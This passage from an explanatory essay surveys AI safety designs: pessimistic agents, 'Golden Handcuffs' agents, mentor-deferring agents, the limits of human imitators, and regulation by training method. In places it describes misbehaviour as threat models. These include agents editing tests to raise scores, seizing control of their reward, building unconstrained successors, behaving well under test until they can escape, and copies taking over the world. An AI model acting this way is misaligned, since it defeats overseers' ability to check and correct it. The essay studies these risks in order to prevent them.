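Both values in Corollary 6 start from the agent's situation at the time. If the agent has already lost the database, the corollary compares it with an engineer who takes over after the loss. Theorem 11 addresses avoiding the loss.

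For that theorem, the designer chooses limits on computing time and memory, and the agent considers every world-model that a program can run within them. Let E be any event that a program can recognise within closely related limits. Then

probability that the agent never causes E for the first time ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/w_E.

Here w_E is the starting weight of a world-model that matches the true world until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No evidence before then can lower this model's weight relative to the true model's. If β is high enough for the agent to keep this model, any plan that immediately causes E has a worst case of zero reward, so the agent does something else or lets the mentor decide.

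Uncertainty about what follows a new event restrains this agent because it plans for the worst of the possibilities it still considers. The proof that KL penalties can fail used a similar construction, but the agent in that proof exploited similar uncertainty in the imitator.

The agent may need to be extremely pessimistic. If w_E is one in a billion and the designer accepts a 1% chance of failure, β has to be at least 0.99999999999. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long period in which the mentor makes every decision would help, because the true model and its doomed twin would both gain weight. If w_E rose to one in 2,000, a β of 0.999995 would be enough.

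Nobody has to define E in advance, or even be able to recognise it when it happens. But the theorem concerns actions that cause E immediately, and an action that will probably cause E next year is a different event. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (michaelcohen, 2020), the forum post that introduced the paper, notes that the theorem also covers such an action if a program can recognise it within the limits, though recognising it may be much harder.

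The theorem also doesn't limit how often the agent repeats something that has already happened. Suppose the engineer once deleted an old database with the owner's permission. "A database disappears" then has a precedent, so the theorem protects the other databases only when applied to a more specific event that has none, such as "a database in daily use disappears". Similarly, if the engineer regularly edits tests for good reasons, the theorem gives little protection against an agent that edits them to raise its score. A quantilizer would limit how much more often the agent edits tests than the engineer does, while the pessimistic agent may edit them every time.

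### Room to outperform the mentor

Cohen and Hutter's only proof that the pessimistic agent does better than its mentor covers a toy case, in which the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 0.5. At every level of pessimism, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half of the time, so it earns more than the mentor's average of 0.75. No theorem shows that the agent will do better than a human mentor at anything difficult.

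An observer who watches long enough will therefore become 99% certain that nobody is tossing a fair coin, although the mentor's choices alone would rarely give that impression. Theorem 11 implies that, with a high enough β, the agent probably won't make the choice that convinces the observer. The mentor must then make it, by tossing a fair coin that happens to land heads. So when an outcome builds up gradually, the guarantee may only determine whether the agent or the mentor takes the last step.

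For harder tasks, Cohen and Hutter argue informally that people often overlook patterns that their own observations make 99% certain, and that a 99% pessimistic agent should be able to use those patterns. The engineer may have moved backups to other disks many times, and at other times changed the order in which reports run, without noticing that the reports are slow whenever a backup uses the same disk. An agent that knows the effects of both steps can combine them into a timetable the engineer would not have thought of.

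Even this timetable is new in some sense. If it sets the order of 200 jobs, a world-model in which disaster follows that exact order needs a long description and so has very little weight, and the agent can usually ignore it. A world-model in which disaster follows the first time a report finishes in under a second is much simpler, so it has more weight. The agent therefore has the most freedom when distinguishing its improvements from ordinary work takes a long description.

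Pessimism may also discourage an agent from seizing control of its reward. Suppose the agent keeps two explanations of its reward. In the first, reward depends on how satisfied its operators are, and in the second, on which keys someone presses on a certain computer. Taking over the keyboard would earn a great deal under the second explanation but very little under the first, and a pessimistic agent judges the plan by the lower figure. Cohen expects this to need much less pessimism than Theorem 11 does. He and Hutter present the argument only as a reason to study pessimism, because it depends on the agent keeping the first explanation.

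### Golden Handcuffs

In April 2026, Aram Ebtekar and Michael Cohen described a simpler design in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. The title refers to pay so good that an employee won't risk leaving. The agent's actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its world-models allow a reward as low as −L, where L is a large number that the designer chooses. After long experience of ordinary rewards, the agent could, by its own models, lose much more than it could gain by trying something new.

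Suppose L is 1,000 and familiar work has a value of 0.8. A new plan would give a reward of 1 at every step, but with a small chance of giving −1,000 at every step instead. If the agent puts that chance at 0.1%, the plan's value is 0.999 − 1, or about zero, and the agent rejects it. If it puts the chance at 0.01%, the value is about 0.90 and the agent goes ahead. In both cases it maximises ordinary expected reward, without searching for a worst case.

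Mentors act on two kinds of occasion:

- *For safety.* If even the best available plan has a value of −1 or less, a mentor takes the next step. With L at 1,000, a chance of about 0.2% that the worst reward has begun for good is enough to trigger this.
- *For learning.* At step t, with probability t^(−1/3), a randomly chosen mentor takes over for a number of steps equal to ln t / [6(1 − γ)]. The discount factor γ determines how far ahead the agent looks.

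The number of safety interventions is finite, and its expected value is at most L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w), where w is the starting weight of the true world. With L = 1,000, γ = 0.99 and w at one in a million, the bound is about 1.4 million steps over the agent's whole life. Learning periods never end, but they slowly become rarer. With the same γ, mentors would still be in control about 70% of the time after a million steps, and about a quarter of the time after a billion.

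Ebtekar and Cohen measure performance by regret, which is how far the agent's prospects fall short of those of whichever mentor would do best from the same situation. For any fixed margin, the number of steps among the first T on which regret exceeds that margin grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε), for every ε above zero, so the share of such steps approaches zero. The 2020 paper covers only one mentor and gives no rate. But the underlying bound on total squared regret includes the term 6(L + 1)²T^(2/3). With L at 1,000, this term alone is larger than T until the agent has taken about 2 × 10²⁰ steps, so the bound guarantees nothing over any realistic lifetime.

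The safety theorem defines novelty using a random program that reads the history so far and may halt at some point. The novelty of the present moment is the probability that such a program halts exactly now. A short program could halt the first time the customer table is empty, so that moment would be quite novel. No short program singles out an ordinary Tuesday afternoon, so its novelty would be low. Theorem 5 shows that a mentor takes over whenever novelty reaches C/(L + 1), where C is a fixed constant, and that the novelty of the agent's own actions always stays below this threshold. This is because, much as in the 2020 proof, for every program that halts now there is a world-model in which rewards are −L from now on, and that model is consistent with every past observation.

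Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises an event E. Corollary 6 of the paper gives a condition, with a different constant C:

if L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C), the agent never causes E until a mentor has.

Unlike the guarantee for the pessimistic agent, this one has no probability of failure. A larger L also means that mentors must have caused the event more times before the agent can. If L is 1,000 times the minimum, they must have caused it at least 36 times.

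Each extra bit in the description of E doubles the required L. An event whose shortest description takes 100 bytes needs an L of about 10²⁴¹, even before allowing for the constant. The performance bound grows with the square of L, so protecting against complicated disasters makes the bound even weaker.

When there are several mentors, the performance result requires only one good mentor, and poor ones do little harm in the long run, but the safety result requires all of them to avoid E. A company that adds a bold engineer to its mentors raises the lower bound on the agent's performance, but anything that engineer might do could become a precedent for the agent.

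### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Plaut and colleagues model the risk of irreparable harm by giving each action in each situation a probability of avoiding catastrophe. The chance of getting through the whole task is the product of these probabilities. Because small risks add up over a long task, the researchers require the agent's *total* extra risk, compared with the mentor's, to approach zero as the task gets longer.

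The agent never learns these probabilities and observes no rewards. It learns only from the mentor's answers, and an assumption called *local generalization* lets it use them in other situations. The assumption is that if the agent applies the mentor's advice for one situation to another, the chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from what the mentor's own choice in the second situation would give by at most a constant times the distance between the two situations. For example, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray and a similar 3.1 mm spot probably carry about the same risk of cancer.

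The agent runs an ordinary learning program that predicts what the mentor would do. It acts on a prediction only if the mentor has already recommended that action in a sufficiently similar situation. Otherwise it asks the mentor, follows the answer and records it. It also occasionally asks at random to improve its predictions. The database agent would restart a server without asking only if the engineer had already recommended a restart in much the same circumstances.

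How often it has to ask depends on how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. If this number is n and the task has T steps, then, apart from constants and slowly growing factors,

extra risk of catastrophe ≈ T^(−1/(2n+2)), and
number of questions ≈ T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

As T grows, the first quantity approaches zero, and so does the second as a share of T. For a task of a million steps with n = 1, the second formula gives about 32,000 questions. With n = 10 it gives over 500,000, and a realistic description of a company's computers would need far more than ten numbers. Plaut and colleagues call their bounds "only barely sublinear" when n is large. They expect that a record of the mentor's earlier decisions could considerably reduce the number of questions.

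Theorem 10 uses this to guarantee that the agent's total reward falls short of the mentor's by at most about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so the average shortfall per step approaches zero as T grows. The proof assumes that any departure from the path the mentor would have taken could lose up to T in reward, but the total probability of a departure shrinks as T grows.

This design uses a stricter comparison than the other two. The mentor and the agent start from the same place and work separately, so if the agent does lasting damage early on, it will still be behind the mentor at the end. However, an agent that observes no rewards has no way to find a better policy than the mentor's.

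Vanessa Kosoy proved a stronger result in 2019. Plaut and colleagues explain that Kosoy's agent can approach the best possible reward even if the mentor is mediocre, provided that the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. The agent learns which of the mentor's actions work best and stops copying the others. Low-temperature sampling similarly removes a demonstrator's random errors, but Kosoy's agent uses reward to identify the best action, so that action need not be the mentor's most common one. The proof requires a finite number of situations and hypotheses.

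| | Pessimistic agent | Golden Handcuffs | Asking when unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main assumptions | The true world and the mentor's policy are among the candidates | The true world is computable and its rewards are never negative | Similar situations carry similar risks, and the agent can measure similarity exactly |
| Floor on performance | One mentor, with no rate | The best of several mentors, with a rate | One mentor, with a rate |
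| Starting point of the comparison | The agent's current situation | The agent's current situation | The beginning of the task |
| Better than the mentor? | Possible, but proved only in a toy case | Possible, but unproved | No means of finding improvements |
| Protection | Probably never the first to cause an event that a program can recognise within the limits | Never the first to cause an event with a short enough description | Total risk of catastrophe close to the mentor's |

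### When everything is new

Any moment is unprecedented under some description. The database agent's step number 4,817,203, for example, has never happened before. An agent that treated every such description as a warning would never act. Cohen and Hutter's agent ignores world-models outside β, and the Golden Handcuffs agent ignores moments whose novelty is too low, so both depend on the length of the program needed to recognise an event.

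The length of a program can be a poor guide to how simple or important people find the event it describes. "The millionth step" has a short description, so a Golden Handcuffs agent with a large enough L would hand over to a mentor at that step for no useful reason. "Everyone is probably about to be dead", one of Cohen's examples, is short in English, but a program to recognise it from the agent's record of screens and keystrokes might be enormous. The designer does not have to write this program, but β or L must be large enough to cover it, and nobody knows how large that is.

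As with online imitation, these guarantees can also block unprecedented successes, such as a cure for a disease that no doctor can treat. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent could not be the first to achieve such a result if L is large enough to protect against events of the same complexity. They suggest using more capable or adventurous mentors, if someone can show that these are safe. In his forum post, michaelcohen wrote that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe "might never learn to be particularly superhuman". Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that such an agent might always defer to the mentor and so be useless. He doubted that any method that ignores what people value could both rule out all catastrophes and compete with other AI. Still, he thought people underrated the point that avoiding extinction may only require AI systems not to do extreme things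 in new situations.

A later post, *safety cases for pessimism*, proposes making the agent pessimistic only about chosen questions, such as whether it is telling a lie. The agent could then ignore far-fetched worries, such as whether God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays. This would give it more freedom to make discoveries, but developers would need examples of truths and lies to train it on. They would also have to choose in advance which harms matter. The original design didn't require this, which was a large part of its appeal.

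### When the mentor is wrong

All three designs rely on the mentor, but the mentor doesn't have to be able to recognise every dangerous plan. Cohen and Hutter see this as an advantage over having a person approve or veto an agent's proposals. An engineer might approve a harmful series of 500 commands without understanding it, but would be very unlikely to type that series unprompted.

A mentor's record is a weaker guide to how safely the mentor will act once the agent has been in charge for months. An engineer who takes over partway through a complicated change, made by an agent that works in unfamiliar ways, may do something they would never do in their normal work. Ebtekar and Cohen recognise that each mentor inherits the consequences of other policies' actions, and say researchers need to study whether mentors can stay safe under these conditions. If a mentor does cause a disaster, the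 guarantees do not protect against the agent repeating it, except that a Golden Handcuffs agent with a larger L needs more precedents before it might do so. However, that agent hands over to a mentor again right after the first disaster, and the mentor could shut it down.

An agent might also build a successor without the same constraints, which the mentor might then be unable to stop. The safety theorem would rule this out if building such a successor were unprecedented and simple to describe. But engineers start new programs every day, and distinguishing a dangerous successor from an ordinary program could take a long description, so the theorem might not apply.

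### Approximations and tests

Nobody can run the full versions of these agents on realistic tasks. The Golden Handcuffs agent is not computable, because it weighs every computable world. Cohen and Hutter's agent is practical only with a very simple set of world-models. Plaut and colleagues' agent needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, and they note that detecting unfamiliar inputs remains a major open problem.

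The code repository *Pessimistic Agents* replaces the weighing of world-models with a method that takes less computation. The program keeps a range of estimates of each action's long-term reward and acts on a low one. The developers report that a version for small worlds, which stores its estimates in a table, showed the behaviour and safety they expected. They had not finished the version with neural networks, and had put a faithful implementation of the original agent on hold.

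*safety cases for pessimism* outlines an approach for larger systems. While the agent works, a second network, the adversary, learns a world-model from the agent's records. The world-model must predict the records almost as well as the best available model, but within that limit the adversary makes the agent's predicted rewards as low as possible. The agent then trains inside this world-model. If the records contain many lies that people discovered and punished, the adversary can construct a world in which every lie is punished, including lies too subtle for people to notice. The agent can try new lies there and learn that they fail. The approach depends on the adversary finding the dangerous possibilities, which is a hard search.

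*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) is a direct test of agents that ask for help. It used CoinRun, a video game in which agents often learn the wrong goal. If the coin is always at the far end of the level in training, for instance, an agent may learn to run to the end instead of getting the coin. The researchers let agents trained with a standard reinforcement learning method ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. According to a 2024 summary of the paper by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where some of the researchers worked, asking for help mostly reduces the problem, but current methods have "substantial weaknesses". One difficulty is that an agent can only ask if it detects that something has changed. If its measure of unfamiliarity ignores the coin's position, a level with the coin in a new place will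 look familiar, and the agent will run past the coin without asking.

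## Whether human-level imitators would be enough

A faithful imitator performs at the level of its demonstrators, and an agent that defers to a cautious mentor may never far exceed human performance either. A developer could accept this limit, as Cohen suggested in 2019, and rely on running many fast copies. That would be enough for some purposes. Cohen's purpose was to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI.

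### What speed and numbers add

Suppose a company runs 1,000 accurate copies of its best engineer at 50 times human speed. In one year they do 1,000 × 50 = 50,000 person-years of work, which would take 100 engineers 500 years. They could review every line of the company's software, and review it again after each change. Copies that cooperate may also manage projects that no single engineer could. *AGIs as collectives* argues that a group of cooperating AI agents would exceed the abilities of any one member, and that humanity is arguably such a group.

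Other work has to wait for events outside the computer. Suppose a team would need ten years to develop a better battery, with eight years of design and analysis and two years of waiting for laboratory tests. The copies would finish the design work in about two months, but the tests would still take two years. The project would go 4.6 times as fast, not 50 times. If w is the share of time spent waiting and s is the speed of the copies, then

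speed-up = 1 / [w + (1 − w)/s].

If w is 0.2, the project can be at most five times as fast, however high the speed. More copies can plan more tests to run in parallel if there are enough laboratories, but they cannot shorten a test that must last a year. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo said he expected physical infrastructure to be the main bottleneck once data centres contain human-level AI, though he also expected a rapid economic transformation to overcome it.

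Extra copies help little when each insight depends on the one before. A problem that takes one person thirty years of continuous thought would take a fast copy about seven months, and the other 999 copies would not shorten that by much. This estimate assumes that the copy can keep learning for thirty years of its own time, which Byrnes doubts. After twenty calendar years, a copy would have a thousand years of experience. No human has lived that long, so it isn't clear what a faithful copy should do by then. Developers could avoid this by restarting the copies often, but each problem would then get many short attempts instead of one long one.

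Some problems may be beyond any person. The 50,000 person-years amount to 1,250 working lives of 40 years. If one life in a thousand would produce the solution, and the lives were independent, the chance that at least one copy succeeds would be about 71%. If only one in a million would produce it, the chance would be about 0.1%, and if none would, it would be zero. Independence is a generous assumption because copies of one engineer share the same blind spots.

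A commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?* suggested copying AI safety researchers and letting the copies solve the safety problems. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) considers a similar plan, in which developers build an AI that is at least an expert in AI research and have it solve alignment before they deploy anything more general. It supports using AI for safety research but argues that the plan is unlikely to work as stated. Safety research could run into all of the limits above, since researchers have to wait for experiments, and nobody knows whether the remaining problems need an insight that no current researcher would have.

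### How many copies it would take

Preventing dangerous AI might need no such insight, since much of the work would be watching, investigating and persuading. In the comments on *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen's main critic, the AI risk writer Wei Dai, asked how many copies the plan would need. Cohen was fairly sure that 7 billion would be enough to take over the world. He thought further discussion might convince him that 1,000 would do, or that ten could earn enough money to pay for rapid growth. But he was not prepared to defend a number low enough to make the plan obviously workable.

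The figure of 7 billion assumed one watcher for each person alive, but Cohen thought one watcher could realistically handle ten. At 50 times human speed, a copy might handle 500, so 1,000 copies could watch half a million people, or one fairly large city. Watching only the organisations with enough computing power to build advanced AI would take far fewer copies, as long as nobody could hide a project from them.

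Growing from ten copies to 7 billion takes about 29 doublings, or nearly fifteen years if the number doubles every six months. Dai pointed out that rivals could meanwhile build profitable agents for work that requires little understanding of people. They would need less computing power to start and could then begin their own doublings.

Cohen's answer relied on a lead in computing power. Suppose the careful team has ten times as much as its strongest reckless rival. Cohen argued that an agent able to take over the world has to predict people about as well as an imitator does and also learn to plan. So the rival would need at least ten times as long to build that agent as the careful team would need to build one imitator. In that time, the careful team could have ten imitators at work. If it trained one imitator and then stopped updating it, it could run many more copies, because training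 a model takes much more computing power than running it.

### Whether a dangerous agent is easier to build

Dai thought a dangerous agent would probably be easier to build than an accurate imitator. Many possible minds could do an engineer's job, but few would do it exactly as that engineer does. Dai therefore expected an imitation accurate enough to be safe to require more computing power, research and specialised data than human-level AI. Yudkowsky had made a similar point in his debate with Christiano, in a passage copied into the personal notes of Eli, a forum user. He wrote that imitating the Go master Shusaku well enough to fool a scholar is harder than beating him.

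Dai also argued that an imitator wastes effort on irrelevant details. It has to learn which pictures remind the engineer of a childhood holiday and which typing errors the engineer makes when tired, because nobody can specify in training that these details don't matter. A reward-trained agent models people only as closely as its goal requires. To be dangerous, it may need to learn little more about human values than that people would oppose its plans. As evidence, Dai noted that in multiplayer video games, agents trained with reward tend to reach human level before imitators do.

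Cohen had a reply to each point:

- An imitator only has to predict what people do in the situations it actually meets. An agent that plans has to predict how people would respond to many plans it will never carry out.
- A person's task, and the usual human way of doing it, determine most of what the person does. The errors that remain in a good imitator would therefore mostly concern quirks, which are safe to get wrong.
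- Games give reward-trained agents an unusual advantage. Such an agent can assume that the other players act much as it does, so its own policy doubles as a model of them.
- An imitator with slightly wrong values is still very far from indifference to human life, and it would pursue its goals as people do, lazily and with common sense.

He conceded that learning from reward takes far less data for tasks such as chess, which don't require understanding people. But he thought an agent would need to predict how clever and suspicious people reason in order to take over the world, and he suggested this might be the crux of the disagreement. Dai accepted this claim for the sake of argument, but still thought an AI might work out how to kill everyone without such a good model of people.

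Developments since 2019 support Cohen's view of how developers would reach general ability. By training models to predict a vast supply of human writing, they obtained broad abilities that nobody had achieved with reward alone. But these models loosely imitate millions of writers, and nobody has shown an imitation of one engineer, or one household, that stays accurate through months of varied work. Meanwhile, reward-trained agents have attacked real computer systems and proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. Dai was therefore right that powerful agents would arrive before accurate imitators.

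Both of them discussed the imitator and the agent mainly as rival projects, but developers make agents by training imitators further with reward. Cohen estimated that an agent would need h steps of training to predict people and d more to take over the world, with d much smaller than h. If so, a finished imitator would need little more training to become a dangerous agent, and anyone who stole the careful team's imitator could skip most of the work. The companies with the most computing power also train with reward, so no careful team has the lead that Cohen's argument depends on.

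### Copies too fast to supervise

Speed also makes it harder for people to guide the copies. In the thread, Cohen described an imitator that asks the humans whenever it expects to learn enough from their answer, a precursor to the online imitator he later analysed with Hutter and Nanda. Dai saw a problem with this. At 50 times human speed, a copy does 50 days of work in one day. If it then asks an engineer for the next line of a program, the engineer has seen none of that work and would need 50 days to go through it at normal speed.

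Cohen accepted that the humans might have time to review only about the last hundred actions, and he withdrew his suggestion that the imitator could learn new skills from a textbook. He and Dai agreed that even a perfect imitator would act like a person who loses their memory between steps but can read their own notes. Dai thought such a person would program worse than usual. Cohen hoped good notes would help, and that a single action could be a large piece of a program. A developer could also freeze the imitator and stop asking the humans, but would lose the protection that asking provides.

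### People with unusual power

The commenter shminux also worried that people are fairly harmless mainly when they have little power over others, and the plan's copies would have a great deal of power because they would police the world. Dai shared this concern, and in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* compared human values to machine learning systems that fail on unfamiliar inputs. Even well-meaning AI could give people so much power so quickly, or put them in such new situations, that their moral development could not keep up.

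Copying makes this worse than it is in ordinary government. Suppose one person in a hundred would abuse the power to read everyone's messages. Among 1,000 different people with that power, about ten would abuse it, and the other 990 might stop them. With 1,000 copies of one person, there is a 99% chance that none would abuse it and a 1% chance that they all would, leaving none of them to object. Copying many different people avoids this problem. Cohen's proposal allows for that, since an imitator trained on many households could act like any one of them.

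The copies might also face circumstances that no demonstrator has faced. A copy that manages other copies may work out that it is one itself. Dai asked whether it would then panic or develop ambitions of its own, as a person might. Cohen agreed that an accurate copy would start to suspect it was a copy whenever a human with the same evidence would. He did not think this would end in extinction if the demonstrators were well-adjusted people, however strange the circumstances became.

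Cohen also thought that real people could stay in charge of billions of copies. The people would control everything the copies saw and could reward them at almost no cost, an arrangement he called "a dictator's dream". He compared it to keeping order among a vast number of humans, which governments have managed before. Dai replied that no government has found a very robust way to do so, and that holding such power might corrupt the people at the top. Cohen saw a moral danger too, because the copies might have experiences, including imprisonment, but he thought careful design of the training data could prevent it.

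Human-level imitators are more likely to lead to tyranny than to extinction. A few people in command of millions of obedient copies of one would have more power than any ruler in history, and the safety argument for imitation doesn't cover how they would use that power.

### The cost of refusing reward

A company that stops at imitation gives up ability that its competitors will have. Byrnes calls this loss a "horrific capability tax", because he thinks an imitator cannot learn a new field as a person can. In *Six AI Risk/Strategy Ideas* (2019), Dai wrote that imitations can be faster and cheaper than people but not smarter, which puts them at a disadvantage against other agents. Speed and numbers do not make up for this, because a company can also run many fast copies of a reward-trained agent.

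When a computer can check the answers, running an imitator many times can replace some of what training with reward adds. Yue and colleagues found that a base model given hundreds of attempts can solve at least as many problems as its reward-trained version. A company with a reliable checker could therefore collect many attempts from the imitator and keep the correct solutions, but it might have to pay for hundreds of attempts at each problem. Most work that customers want has no such checker, so the company would have no way to tell which attempt to use. The expense and the lack of checkers give developers a strong commercial reason to train with reward.

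Dai suggested closing part of the gap by giving the imitators an *oracle*, an AI that only answers questions, so they could ask what would probably happen if they took a certain action. But an oracle trained to predict accurately might learn to give answers that make themselves come true. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) discusses a way to prevent this. The developers hide the oracle's answers to a random selection of questions. People answer these questions on their own, and an automatic system scores the oracle by how close its answers were to theirs. People see the oracle's answers to all other questions, but those answers aren't scored, so the oracle can't raise its score by influencing people. Cohen did not see what this would add to ordinary prediction. An oracle that learns only from people's answers is another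 imitator, so any superhuman ability would have to come from questions that events or instruments can settle.

A company could also accept the disadvantage, but few seem likely to do so alone. In a joint statement, industry leaders, including the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, acknowledged that every company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Kokotajlo expects competition between the United States and China to override normal safety considerations. In the interview with Rodriguez, he warned against relying on developers to pause on their own at the last minute to solve alignment, and called for systemic solutions. Stopping at imitation would probably require similar rules for everyone.

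### Regulating by type of training

Such rules could follow the distinction Cohen and Hutter draw between imitators and long-term planning agents. They worry that efforts to restrict the agents will stall if combined with heavy restrictions on safer systems. A rule that restricted only the agents would have fewer opponents and would leave developers a legal way to keep working.

Cohen had already made the restrictive half of this proposal in *Science* in 2024, with Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* argues that nobody can safely test a sufficiently capable long-term planning agent. A test that gives the agent a real chance to escape human control is dangerous, but without that chance the agent may recognise the test and behave well until it gets one. The article therefore proposes that governments forbid developers from building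 such agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

The category is hard to apply because almost every leading model begins as an imitator and is then trained with reward. A regulator would have to decide how much reward training, and over how long a time horizon, turns a model into a long-term planning agent. The horizon is hard to measure because it depends on the length of each step. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 gives little weight to rewards more than a few hundred steps away, which is about a minute if each step is a keystroke but a year or so if each step is a day's work. A broad definition would cover many of the industry's main products, while a narrow one might exempt the agents that worry Cohen and his co-authors most.

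Developers could also evade a rule that covers only the last training method. A company could train an agent with reward, record what it does, and train a new network to imitate the record. The new network would be trained purely by imitation, but it would be imitating an agent that the rule forbids. The rule would therefore also have to require human demonstrators, and inspectors would need to trace where the training data came from. Tracing is becoming difficult even for honest developers, because so much recent text on the web comes from AI.

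The main laws that took effect in 2025 and 2026 do not distinguish imitators from reward-trained agents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in September 2025, covers models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations, including reinforcement learning and other later training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, whatever the training method. A very large pure imitator would face the same duties as a reward-trained agent of the same size. Aguirre, in the March 2025 version of a proposal first published in 2023, would also limit computing power, and would prevent developers from building systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. The second restriction depends on what a system can do, so a reward-trained tool with a narrow purpose could be permitted.

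Computing power is easier to measure than the purpose of training, which helps to explain why lawmakers chose it. To apply Cohen and Hutter's distinction, a regulator could require permission before developers add long-term reward to training, and inspect training records to enforce the rule. But the controls on resources proposed in the *Science* article would presumably cover powerful base models too, since a developer can turn one into an agent with comparatively little further training. Regulators could then let companies use a strong imitator quite freely, but they would have to guard its weights almost as closely as those of the agent it could become.
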